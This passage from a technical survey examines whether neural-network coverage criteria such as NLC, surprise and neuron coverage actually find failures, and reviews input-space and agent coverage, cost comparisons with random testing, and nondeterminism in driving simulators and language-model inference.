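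The number of pairs also grows quickly with layer size. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs between them. Sun and colleagues tried counting only the pairs with the ten largest weights leading into each neuron, which would leave 10,000 of that million, and found similar coverage on their digit classifiers.

### Surprise coverage and NLC

Surprise coverage uses surprise adequacy, which scores how unusual an input's activations are compared with those on the training data. The tester divides the scores from 0 to an upper limit U into m equal buckets:

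Surprise coverage = (number of buckets that contain at least one test) / m

If U is 3 and there are five buckets, two pictures with scores of 0.33 and 2 fall in different buckets and give 40% coverage. If the tester had set U at 1.5, the second picture would not have counted toward coverage, even though it is more surprising than the first.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argued that thresholds and buckets discard too much information, and that neurons in a layer work together and so should not count separately. Their criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), uses the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For a layer with m neurons:

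NLC = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

When i and j are the same neuron, the covariance is the variance of its outputs. A network's NLC is the sum over its layers. NLC needs no threshold, and it is high when a layer's outputs vary widely across the tests.

Yuan and colleagues tested the criteria on 10,000 real photographs and on 100,000 noisy copies made from 100 photographs. One older measure is the number of distinct patterns of the ten most active neurons in each layer. It was 10,000 for the real photographs and 100,000 for the copies, which is just the number of images in each set. For the same network, NLC increased by 1.03 with the real photographs and by 0.47 with the copies.

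Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, objected that noisy copies can produce diverse neuron outputs. They found that the outputs for noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen photographs were close to those for the full test set, while the outputs for copies of 100 similar photographs differed from it almost 200 times as much. The assumed ranking of the test sets is therefore weak evidence for NLC. But a measure that rises with every noisy copy would still be a poor guide to which kinds of object a test set lacks.

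### What a coverage criterion should satisfy

Kim and colleagues' more basic objection is that NLC lacks three properties that testers expect of any coverage criterion:

- **Monotonicity:** adding tests never lowers coverage. If test set Y contains all of test set X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y).
- **Order independence:** running the same tests in a different order gives the same coverage.
- **A known maximum:** the tester can report coverage as a share of a goal and decide when to stop.

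NLC has none of the three, but criteria that count neurons, sections, pairs or buckets have all of them, because a new test can add items to the count but cannot remove any.

If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, its outputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, although the larger test set includes everything in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues knew that variance could fall and ignored any new tests that would lower the score, so the score depends on the order in which tests are added. If the tests with outputs of +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two have no effect. If the tests with outputs of +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, then rises to 62.5 when the other two are added.

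To measure how much test order affects NLC, Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test sets 20 times and compared the highest and lowest scores. The lowest was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest for three networks trained on small colour photographs, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it for three trained on ImageNet. An engineer who saw coverage fall by a tenth after updating a network could not tell whether the update or the test order caused the drop.

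They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score in every network they examined, so NLC in effect measures one layer. Within a layer, different patterns of covariance can give the same score. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one test set, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of the other two, which have a covariance of 0 with each other. In another, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 has a covariance of 0 with both. In both cases, the variances and covariances add up to 16, counting each pair twice.

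Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which measures the volume that the outputs occupy. It is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. They accept that this would not fix the three basic problems. The determinant would also be zero whenever the test set has no more tests than the layer has neurons, which could easily happen in a large network.

### NLC as a guide for searching

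A search needs less from a measure than a tester who is deciding when to stop. It only has to recognise when a new input is unlike the earlier ones, and Kim and colleagues agree that NLC can be useful for this. Yuan and colleagues tested it by starting from 1,000 photographs and repeatedly altering them, for example by rotating, blurring or darkening them. The program kept an altered picture if it raised coverage and passed a check on how much it had changed. It stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours. The table shows how many of the pictures it kept caused errors in one type of network:

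| Guide | Small colour photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random alteration | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| k-multisection | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Boundary | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Top-k | 844 of 1,458 | 3,127 of 3,967 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

The searches based on neuron counts often stopped finding alterations that raised coverage, and the search based on k-multisection coverage never found one. NLC responds to small changes and has no maximum, so the program could always look for a higher value. The lack of a maximum is therefore an advantage in a search, although it makes NLC unsuitable as a stopping rule.

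The comparison with random alteration isn't entirely fair, though. The random program kept the first altered picture in every round without checking how much it had changed, while the program guided by NLC could try up to 50 alterations per round. The table therefore doesn't show how many failures each method would find with the same number of runs of the network.

### Combinations of operating conditions

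Testers can measure coverage of the input space, rather than neuron activity, by listing the conditions in which the system will operate and dividing each into a few values. If they find that no test combines dense fog with a wet road, for example, they know which test to run next. Finding that a particular neuron has never been active is hard to act on, because engineers can't tell which situations are missing from a test set even from a perfect measure of neuron activity.

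The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten conditions, such as fog, light and road surface, with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. At 1.2 minutes per simulation, running one scene from each cell would take about 22 years on one machine.

Combinatorial testing requires only that every pair of values from different conditions appear together in at least one test. With 10 conditions of five values each, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these, one for each pair of conditions, so at least 25 tests are needed. Requiring every combination of three values raises the total to 15,000.

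This approach works if failures depend on only a few conditions. If the driving policy fails when a pedestrian steps out late in dense fog, a test set that covers every pair of conditions includes at least one such scene. If the policy fails only when the road is also wet, the test set may well miss the failure because that scene may have a dry road. Even a scene with the right conditions may not reveal a learned policy's failure if it is run only once. If the policy hits the pedestrian in six runs out of ten, a single run has a 40% chance of missing the failure, yet the tester would record the pair as covered.

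### Features learned from the inputs

Engineers can only cover the conditions they think to list. Kim and colleagues describe a method, Input Domain Coverage, that takes its conditions from the data. The tester trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers, called latent features, and approximately rebuilds the input from them. The tester then applies combinatorial testing to the latent features. Ten features divided into five ranges each again give 1,125 pairs to cover.

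The method needs no access to the network under test, so the same coverage goals apply to every network that does the task. Kim and colleagues say it complements measures based on neurons. However, a latent feature may have no obvious meaning, so an engineer may learn that no test combines a low value of feature 3 with a high value of feature 7 without knowing what such a picture would show. The autoencoder may also have no feature for a situation that is absent from its training data.

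### Probabilities of operating conditions

A coverage count weights every cell equally, however often the cell occurs in use. A test set that covers pairs evenly would place about a fifth of its scenes in the densest fog, even if only 1% of driving happened in such fog. Wiesbrock therefore argues that combinatorial test sets can't support claims about how well a system performs in its operating domain.

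He proposes attaching probabilities to an ontology, a structured description of the operating domain. For an automatic train, it would include the weather, the track, the signals, the roads that cross the line, and any people or animals nearby. Listing a separate probability for every combination of conditions would be impractical, since ten conditions with five values each would need 9,765,625 entries. The engineer instead gives the overall frequency of each value, which takes only 50 numbers in this example, and describes how some conditions depend on others, such as temperature on season. An algorithm then computes a complete probability model, and the tester draws scenes from it.

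Such a model is only as accurate as the frequencies and dependencies the engineer specifies, but it makes coverage figures more informative. For example, a tester could report that the untested cells make up 60% of all cells but only 2% of expected driving. Wiesbrock's objection matters most when measuring a failure rate, since a tester looking for failures may benefit from the extra fog.

### Coverage for language-model agents

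Language-model agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps, have parts that are easier to list than neurons. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five kinds of coverage for them: the tools an agent uses, the decision paths it takes, the states it reaches, the boundary cases it meets, and the language models it runs on. The paper presents a proof that coverage measured this way is monotonic.

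Suppose a customer service agent has six tools, including one that issues refunds. If the tests use only four of them, tool coverage in its simplest form is 4/6. This is similar to code coverage, because a tool that no test has called may contain a fault that the tests could not have revealed. But calling the refund tool once doesn't show that the agent refunds the right amount or refuses an invalid claim. Measuring coverage of paths, or sequences of tool calls, captures more of this behaviour, but six tools allow 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences of just five calls.

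Testers can calculate this coverage from recordings of earlier runs, including real use, without running the agent again. They may find that customers often lead the agent along a path that no test has followed. However, an agent can take different paths when it receives the same request twice, so its coverage depends on what happened in each run as well as on the choice of tests. For example, running the same test set again could cover a fifth tool.

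## Checking whether higher coverage finds more failures

Raising coverage takes labels and computing time that a tester could use for random tests, so it is worthwhile only if the resulting tests reveal more than random ones would. Supporters of coverage make three claims, which need separate evidence. The detection claim is that a test set with higher coverage contains more failures than another of the same size. The diversity claim is that its inputs are more varied. The guidance claim is that a search finds more failures if it keeps the inputs that raise coverage.

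A diverse test set doesn't necessarily contain many failures. A set of 1,000 pictures showing every kind of roadside object would be diverse but contain few failures if the classifier labeled most of them correctly. A set of 1,000 slightly altered copies of one misclassified picture could contain 1,000 failures with almost no variety.

### The effect of adding more tests

Early evidence that higher coverage finds more failures came from experiments that added adversarial examples to a test set and found that coverage rose. But the new set was also twice as large, which can raise coverage by itself. Chen, Yan and colleagues separated the two effects in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020). Their initial set of 5,000 small colour photographs had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead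 raised it to 64.50%.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, had already questioned the evidence from coverage-guided searches. In a short preliminary study, they found that adversarial examples lie throughout the small cells into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour, while natural inputs are sparse. A search for errors can therefore succeed in almost any cell. They argued that tools which searched for both errors and coverage probably owed their success to the search for errors. DeepXplore's results fit this explanation, since adding the coverage term to its objective had reduced the number of disagreements it found.

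### Comparing test sets of equal size

To test the detection claim properly, Chen and colleagues kept the size of the test sets fixed. They used nine pairs of datasets and networks, covering photographs, steering and speech. For each pair and each method of attack, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then calculated the rank correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. A correlation of 1 means that coverage always rises with the share, and −1 means that it always falls. The table shows the results for two criteria across 29 combinations of network and attack:

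| Correlation | k-multisection | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.4 or more | 1 | 5 |
| Positive, below 0.4 | 6 | 9 |
| Not significant | 9 | 12 |
| Negative | 13 | 3 |

Strong activation, which counts neurons that exceed their highest training output, did best of the five neuron-based criteria in the main study, but even its correlation with the number of adversarial inputs in a test set was usually weak or absent. The criteria also contradicted one another. When the attack blocked out parts of the pictures given to one steering network, the correlation was −0.99 for k-multisection coverage and 0.79 for boundary coverage. A tester who chose the sets with the highest k-multisection coverage would have picked those with the fewest adversarial inputs, which usually had low boundary coverage. In a smaller experiment with sign-sign coverage, the neural-network version of MC/DC,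 the correlation was −0.54.

Surprise coverage looked more promising. The likelihood-based version had a correlation of at least 0.4 on five of the nine pairs, and of 0.91 or 0.92 on handwritten digits. But these results depended on the upper limit for the surprise scores. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the top 10% of scores, the correlations on digits fell to between −0.23 and 0.08, and those for one photograph classifier fell from 0.54–0.71 to about −0.85. Nobody has established how to choose the limit for a new network, so two testers could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

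The same study included test sets with no adversarial inputs, which are closer to the inputs a network receives in use. Of 61 combinations of criterion and network, 45 showed no significant correlation between coverage and the share of errors, 13 showed a weak positive correlation and three showed a negative one. Randomly drawn sets contain similar numbers of errors, however, which weakens this evidence against coverage. The digit classifier was 98.68% accurate, so a set of 1,000 pictures would usually contain between 6 and 20 errors, leaving little variation for even a useful criterion to correlate with.

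### Raising coverage on purpose

A correlation across random test sets doesn't show what happens when a tester deliberately raises coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this by adding a coverage term to two standard attacks. In one of them, the program looks for the change δ to a picture that minimises:

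c · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ D(layer outputs, uniform)

L is low when the network gives a wrong answer, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and c sets the balance between them. D measures how unevenly activity is spread over a layer's neurons, and the sum runs over the chosen layers. A larger λ spreads the activity more evenly, which tends to push more neurons above the threshold.

The researchers varied λ from 0 to 100,000, along with the attack's other settings, and produced 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each. They used four digit classifiers, two photograph classifiers and two steering networks. They measured neuron coverage at four thresholds, then calculated its correlation with three properties of the suites:

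| Property | Results | Strong positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 64 | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 64 | 1 | 44 |
| Output balance | 64 | 3 | 21 |

The two counts for defects use different standards, since "strong positive" requires a correlation of at least 0.7 while "negative" includes weak correlations. There were 23 positive correlations of any strength, 33 negative ones, and eight cases with no correlation. The results therefore show that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide to defects, but not that higher coverage usually makes a test suite much worse.

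The attacks became less successful as the weight on coverage, λ, increased. On average, they succeeded on 65% of pictures with λ at 0, 53% at 1 and 35% at 100,000. Some of this drop may not be specific to coverage, because any second goal can pull the search away from errors. Adding an unrelated penalty of similar strength would have shown how much. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't claim it is useless.

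They also measured naturalness and output balance, which are relevant to the diversity claim. For naturalness, they used two standard scores for computer-generated pictures, one of which compares a set of pictures with real ones. For output balance, they measured how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes. Every suite started with equal numbers of pictures from each class, but some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushed the altered pictures towards those classes. A suite can therefore activate more neurons but produce a narrower range of outputs.

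### Searching and retraining with coverage

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended an earlier comparison of coverage-driven and gradient-based searches, using four datasets and nine networks. The coverage-driven tool, DeepHunter, changed pixels and rotated or blurred images, whereas the gradient-based methods changed only pixels.

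The gradient-based methods found more failures than the coverage-guided methods, as in the earlier study. This is a demanding comparison for coverage, because only the gradient points directly towards errors. We can use it to choose a method when we have the network's weights, but not to judge whether coverage is better than no guidance.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of coverage. Yang and colleagues divided DeepHunter's altered pictures into those that had raised coverage and those that had not, and retrained networks on each group. The retrained networks did not differ significantly in quality, so choosing training pictures because they raised coverage had no clear benefit.

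The study also provides some support for coverage-driven tools. Retraining on examples from either DeepHunter or the gradient-based method didn't fix the failures found by the other. This held even when the researchers restricted DeepHunter to simple pixel changes, so rotation and blurring don't fully explain the difference. The two methods seem to find different weaknesses, which is a reason to run both. But a random search that made the same alterations might also find DeepHunter's kinds of failure.

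### Results for transformer language models

Almost all of this evidence came from networks that process images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The models ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to a Llama model with 7 billion. These are small and old by current standards, so the results may not hold for today's largest models, but this is the most direct evidence available for language models.

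To test whether coverage detects errors, the researchers separated the effect of an error from the effect of a new input. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. In one task, the model judged whether two questions were equivalent. Changing "How" to "Htow" left the model's answer the same, so that version counted as noise. Changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the answer wrong, so that version counted as an error. They then measured how much coverage rose after adding either the 5,000 noisy texts or the 5,000 texts that caused errors.

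On average, the erroneous texts added only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than the noisy ones. (The paper also gives this figure as 0.28, and the rounded values in its table average about 0.23.) In models such as Llama, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 points with noise and 22.1 with errors. The largest difference was for neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, which rose by 1.9 points with noise and 4.1 with errors. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so errors do seem to affect coverage, but too little to help a tester who doesn't already know which texts are wrong. One reason may be that Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over the whole text, which could dilute the effect of a single misspelled word.

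The results for diversity were better. The researchers compared 5,000 real texts with two sets of altered copies made from a small sample, one the same size as the real set and one larger. They expected coverage to be highest for the real texts and lowest for the smaller set of copies. This was true in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. Boundary coverage in the Llama model was 45.0% for the real texts, 36.2% for the larger set of copies and 26.3% for the smaller one.

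A similar experiment tested class balance by comparing 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. For the Llama model, doubling the number of texts from one class raised boundary coverage from 31.3% to 32.7%, while splitting the 5,000 texts between two classes raised it to 45.0%.

Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage anyway, so size explains part of each expected order. Comparisons in which size can't explain the result are more informative. The 5,000 real texts usually had higher coverage than a larger set of copies, and test sets with two classes had higher coverage than sets of the same size with one. This is good evidence that coverage can distinguish very repetitive test sets from varied ones, but not that it can distinguish two reasonably varied sets, which is the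 harder problem testers usually have. Some settings didn't distinguish even repetitive sets from varied ones. At a threshold of 0.25, BERT's neuron coverage rounded to 100% for the real texts and for both sets of copies.

### Guided generation of adversarial texts

Ren and colleagues also tested the guidance claim. Starting from 1,000 texts, they generated 10,000 altered ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions put an altered text back in the queue for further changes if it raised coverage. The table shows how many texts changed the model's answer:

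| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Strong activation | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Boundary | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The paper's abstract reports an increase of 4.56%, which is a rise in percentage points from 15.89% with no guidance to 20.45% with all three criteria together. The combination found 29% more adversarial texts than no guidance. The introduction gives the increase as 3.35%, which doesn't match any row of the table. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 texts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

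Coverage may not have caused the improvement. The random version altered only the original texts, while the guided versions could alter a text repeatedly. Repeated changes take a text further from the original, which makes the network more likely to give a different answer, but the correct answer is also more likely to have changed. The combined version returned a text to the queue if any of the three criteria rose, so its texts probably built up the most changes. A better control would return the same share of texts to the queue at random.

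### Why the assumption fails for neural networks

A neuron below the coverage threshold still takes part in the calculation, unlike a line of code that never runs. If the threshold is 0.75 and a neuron outputs 0.5, the next layer uses that 0.5. The tests may therefore have already revealed the neuron's effect on the answer, even though it counts as uncovered.

The idea that one test can represent a whole class of inputs also breaks down, because the same neurons can be active for right and wrong answers. Suppose a driving network ends by comparing two neurons, A for signs of a pedestrian and B for signs of a clear road. The car brakes if A is greater than B, but a safe car would brake whenever A is greater than 0.8 × B. The table shows two scenes:

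| Scene | A | B | 0.8 × B | Car brakes | Should brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | No | Yes |

Both scenes drive both neurons above 0.75, so the first gives 100% coverage of these two neurons and the second, where the network fails, adds no coverage. Dividing each neuron's range from 0 to 1 into four sections doesn't help, because all the outputs are in the top section. The fault is in how the network weighs the two neurons against each other, so checking that each has been active can't reveal it.

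A tester could use finer sections or count combinations of neurons, but the number of cells soon becomes unmanageable. The digit classifier with 268 neurons has 2²⁶⁸, or about 5 × 10⁸⁰, possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, although many may be impossible to reach. Almost all cells this fine stay empty, but coarser cells mix correct and incorrect answers. Li and colleagues identified this problem when they contrasted sparse natural inputs with widespread adversarial ones.

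Coverage also rises for reasons unrelated to failure. A new input usually produces a new combination of activations in the network, whether its answer is right or wrong. That explains why ordinary photographs raised coverage more than adversarial ones in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, and why harmless spelling errors raised it almost as much as harmful ones. Invalid inputs can raise coverage too.

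### Arguments for keeping coverage

Supporters of coverage can argue that adversarial examples are the wrong test, because an attack can produce thousands of failures by making tiny changes to familiar pictures, whereas coverage is supposed to reveal kinds of input that nobody has tried. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they counted every misclassified input separately, without checking whether several had the same cause. A high-coverage test set might therefore contain fewer failures but more distinct problems. The objection is reasonable, but the claim that coverage helps find failures will lack evidence until someone groups the failures by cause and counts the groups.

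Another argument for measuring a network's coverage is that code coverage is useful despite similar limits. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that found little correlation between code coverage and the number of faults tests detect, yet programmers still use code coverage to find untested code. Low coverage of a network could likewise indicate that a test set is too repetitive, and the diversity results support this use. Ren and colleagues suggest, for example, that developers who can label only a few texts could use coverage to choose a balanced set. However, a random sample from a large pool is often varied already, and counting the network's predicted classes checks balance with much less computation.

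Chen and colleagues suggest combining surprise coverage with information about unusually high neuron outputs, since each did best among measures of its type. The three-criteria search in the table above found more adversarial texts than any single criterion. A combination could detect more kinds of novelty, but it takes more computation and still measures novelty rather than failure.

Covering the input space is more promising than covering neurons, because engineers can act on a missing combination of conditions more easily than on an inactive neuron. A description of the conditions behind a failure, such as a pedestrian stepping out late in dense fog, can also help them find the cause. But the studies above measured activity inside networks, so they don't directly show whether covering operating conditions finds more failures than random testing. *AgentAssay* measures coverage of the tools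 and decision paths that language-model agents use, but the link between that coverage and faults is also still an assumption.

### Comparing coverage with random selection

A team can test the claims on its own system before relying on coverage. For the roadside classifier, the comparison could work as follows:

1. Take a pool of pictures that already have labels, and hide the labels from the selection program.
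2. Draw a random half of the pool. Select 1,000 pictures from it by repeatedly adding the one that raises coverage most, and another 1,000 at random.
3. Reveal the labels, remove invalid pictures, and count the errors in each set. Group similar errors and count the groups as well.
4. Repeat with at least 20 different random halves, and compare the averages.
5. Record the computing time for each method, and give random selection the equivalent of any extra time that coverage used.

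Repeating the comparison matters because random sets vary in how many errors they contain. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of pictures, a random set of 1,000 will usually contain between 11 and 29 errors, so a single coverage-guided set with 26 errors would be weak evidence that coverage helps. A set chosen by the maximum softmax score is also a useful comparison. DeepGini has beaten coverage-based rankings at finding errors, so coverage may be the wrong choice even if it beats random selection.

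A comparison between coverage-guided and random search needs the same starting inputs, alterations and validity checks for both. The random search should also return as many altered inputs to the queue as the guided one, so that using coverage is the only difference.

Accounting for computing time can reverse the result. Suppose the 265 seconds that Ren and colleagues report for the combined criteria were added to the time needed to generate and run the texts. If generating and running 10,000 random texts took 500 seconds, the guided search would take 765 seconds, in which the random search could produce 15,300 texts. At the same rate of success, the random search would find about 2,430 adversarial texts, compared with 2,045 for the guided search. The guided search would find more only if the 10,000 random texts took more than about 925 seconds.

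Coverage can take a long time to compute for large networks. Chen and colleagues needed 41 minutes to measure the k-multisection coverage of 1,000 photographs in one ImageNet classifier. This time matters less when labeling is the main expense or each test is a long simulation. A thousand runs of the emergency braking simulation take 20 hours, so skipping 41 minutes of coverage calculations would leave time for only about 34 more random runs.

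## Repeating tests when the same input gives different results

The determinism assumption, that one run is enough to tell whether a system fails on an input, is also unreliable for learned systems. Suppose a search finds a scene in which the car hits the pedestrian, but when an engineer reruns the scene, the car stops in time. Both results can be correct. If the scene's failure probability F(x) is 0.6, two independent runs will give different results 48% of the time. The engineer's next step should depend partly on the source of the variation.

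### Random choices that designers intend

Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random. The model gives every possible next token a score z, and the program running the model picks a token with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At temperature 0, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

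Simulator designers add randomness to make scenes realistic. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give as examples a simulated laser sensor that occasionally loses weak readings, and other drivers who choose their actions at random, with frequencies taken from real traffic. The system under test may make random choices too. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied a program that uses an evolutionary search to assign lifts to waiting passengers. The search can produce different assignments for the same passengers.

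Testers can usually replay this kind of variation by fixing the random seed. But a fixed seed gives only one of the possible outcomes at x, so to know F(x) they still have to run the scene with many seeds.

### Unintended differences between runs

A simulator does several jobs at once, such as reading sensors and moving cars, and the computer may finish them in a different order each time. The policy may then brake at different moments because it sometimes receives a camera image from before a pedestrian moved and sometimes one from after. Many simulators have a stepped mode that runs the jobs in a fixed order, but a bug can still cause variation. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, warn against scheduling events by the computer's clock. One machine might need ten seconds to simulate one second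 of traffic and another only two, so the same event would happen at different simulated times.

Physics and rendering also cause differences between runs. CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, uses Unreal Engine, software for making games and films, for both. Such engines may prioritise fast graphics over exact repeatability. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated six scenarios at a T-junction in CARLA and found that the paths of cars and pedestrians varied by centimetres. That may be enough to change which of two cars enters the junction first.

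Adding the same numbers can give different results depending on how they are grouped, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 back to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds them in two pairs, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep far more digits, but a neural network or a physics engine performs so many additions that small rounding differences can add up.

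### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues tested whether language models give repeatable outputs at temperature 0. They sent the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions, as described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on Thinking Machines' research blog, *Connectionism*. According to msuiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, all 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge.

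Many programmers had assumed that the cause was concurrency, with a graphics processor finishing its additions in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), in a blog entry on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, had believed this too but found the researchers' argument against it convincing. When a typical language model processes text, it rarely uses the kind of addition whose order depends on which processor core finishes first. The main cause is the number of other people using the server:

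1. The server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch.
2. The size of the batch affects how the program divides the network's long sums into blocks.
3. Different blocks change the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.
4. If two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, the change in rounding can put the other one first.
5. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can be completely different.

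Each calculation would give the same result if the batch were the same, but users can't control which other requests are in their batch. Any server that varies its batch size can have this problem, even if it doesn't use graphics processors.

The researchers rewrote the kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation) for matrix multiplication, attention and a rescaling step, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. The new kernels are slower because the usual ones gain speed by adapting to the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, built a deterministic mode on the same kernels. Testers who reach a model only through a company's servers can't install such kernels,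 so they have to allow for the variation.

### Reproducible answers that change with the wording

Two tokens can still be nearly tied after the kernels are made independent of batch size. Suppose a model receives a harmful request, and the token that begins a refusal has a score of 5.001 while the token that begins a harmful answer has 5.000. At temperature 0, with these kernels, the model refuses every time. At temperature 1, it would pick the two about equally often. Adding a comma to the request changes numbers throughout the calculation, usually by much more than rounding does, and could easily put the harmful answer ahead.

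In the terms used earlier, the new kernels fix ω (everything that varies between runs), but a reworded prompt is a new x. The tester therefore learns no more from a thousand identical refusals to one wording than from a single refusal. To find out how the model handles the request in general, the tester should try several wordings that mean the same thing and sample answers at the temperature users will have. Repeatable runs still help with debugging, because an engineer can change one thing and be sure it caused any difference in the output.

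### Flaky results in driving simulators

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. The researchers left these tests out of their dataset but called for further work on them, because flaky tests make simulation a less reliable check on safety. Discarding them can also remove the scenes where the car sometimes crashes.

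Later studies found much higher shares of flaky tests. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) examined how flakiness affects automated testing and whether a trained classifier can recognise flaky tests from fewer runs. According to a summary by Valle and colleagues, the share of affected tests ranged from 4% to 68% on one measure of flakiness and reached 74% in some setups on another. Rerunning tests changed both the hardness scores and the number of failures a search appeared to have found.

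In their 2025 study, Osikowicz and colleagues cut CARLA's official test routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran each one ten times. The driving system was a trained network with fixed weights, and they concluded that it contributed no randomness. They counted eight kinds of violation, such as collisions and running red lights, and classified a scenario as potentially flaky if the counts differed between any two runs. Of the 128 scenarios, 40 (31.3%) were potentially flaky, and 12 of those showed three or more different results.

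In one scenario, the car met another at a four-way stop. In different runs, it drove through safely, hit the other car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then forced its way through, causing several collisions. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that slight differences in the cars' positions grew into these different outcomes. Results varied most in a scenario where the car drove through a street barrier every time because of a bug, but the simulator recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions.

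A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as flaky even though the car failed every time, so the 31.3% may overstate the share of scenarios that switch between passing and failing. Ten runs can also miss real variation. A scenario that fails in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of passing all ten. Collisions with other vehicles varied the most, while collisions with pedestrians didn't vary at all.

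The same researchers later tested a newer version of CARLA on 220 short routes, each with one dangerous event. They found that 43.6% of the scenarios were flaky, and that runs differed considerably within the first ten seconds. Updating the simulator therefore did not solve the problem. The two percentages don't show that CARLA became less repeatable, because the routes and the version of the driving system had also changed.

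MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, was much more repeatable. None of its 200 scenarios was flaky in the first study, and only three of 1,000 were in the second. However, it had no pedestrians or cyclists and used a different driving network, so part of the difference may come from easier scenes. Testers therefore need to check the simulator and scenarios they use. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes.

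### How noise misleads an adaptive search

Any adaptive search that picks the worst results will pick some that look bad by chance, as HARDEN can when it chooses among rewritten questions. Suppose 1,000 scenes each have a 10% chance of failing on any run, and a tester runs each scene eight times. A given scene has a 0.5% chance of failing at least four times, so about five scenes will. Their measured failure rate will be at least 50%, or at least five times the true rate.

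The tester can correct this by running those five scenes eight more times each. About four of the 40 new runs will fail, which is 10%. This estimate is unbiased because the new runs weren't used to select the scenes. Combining them with the original eight runs per scene would still give about 30%, so the tester should report the new runs separately.

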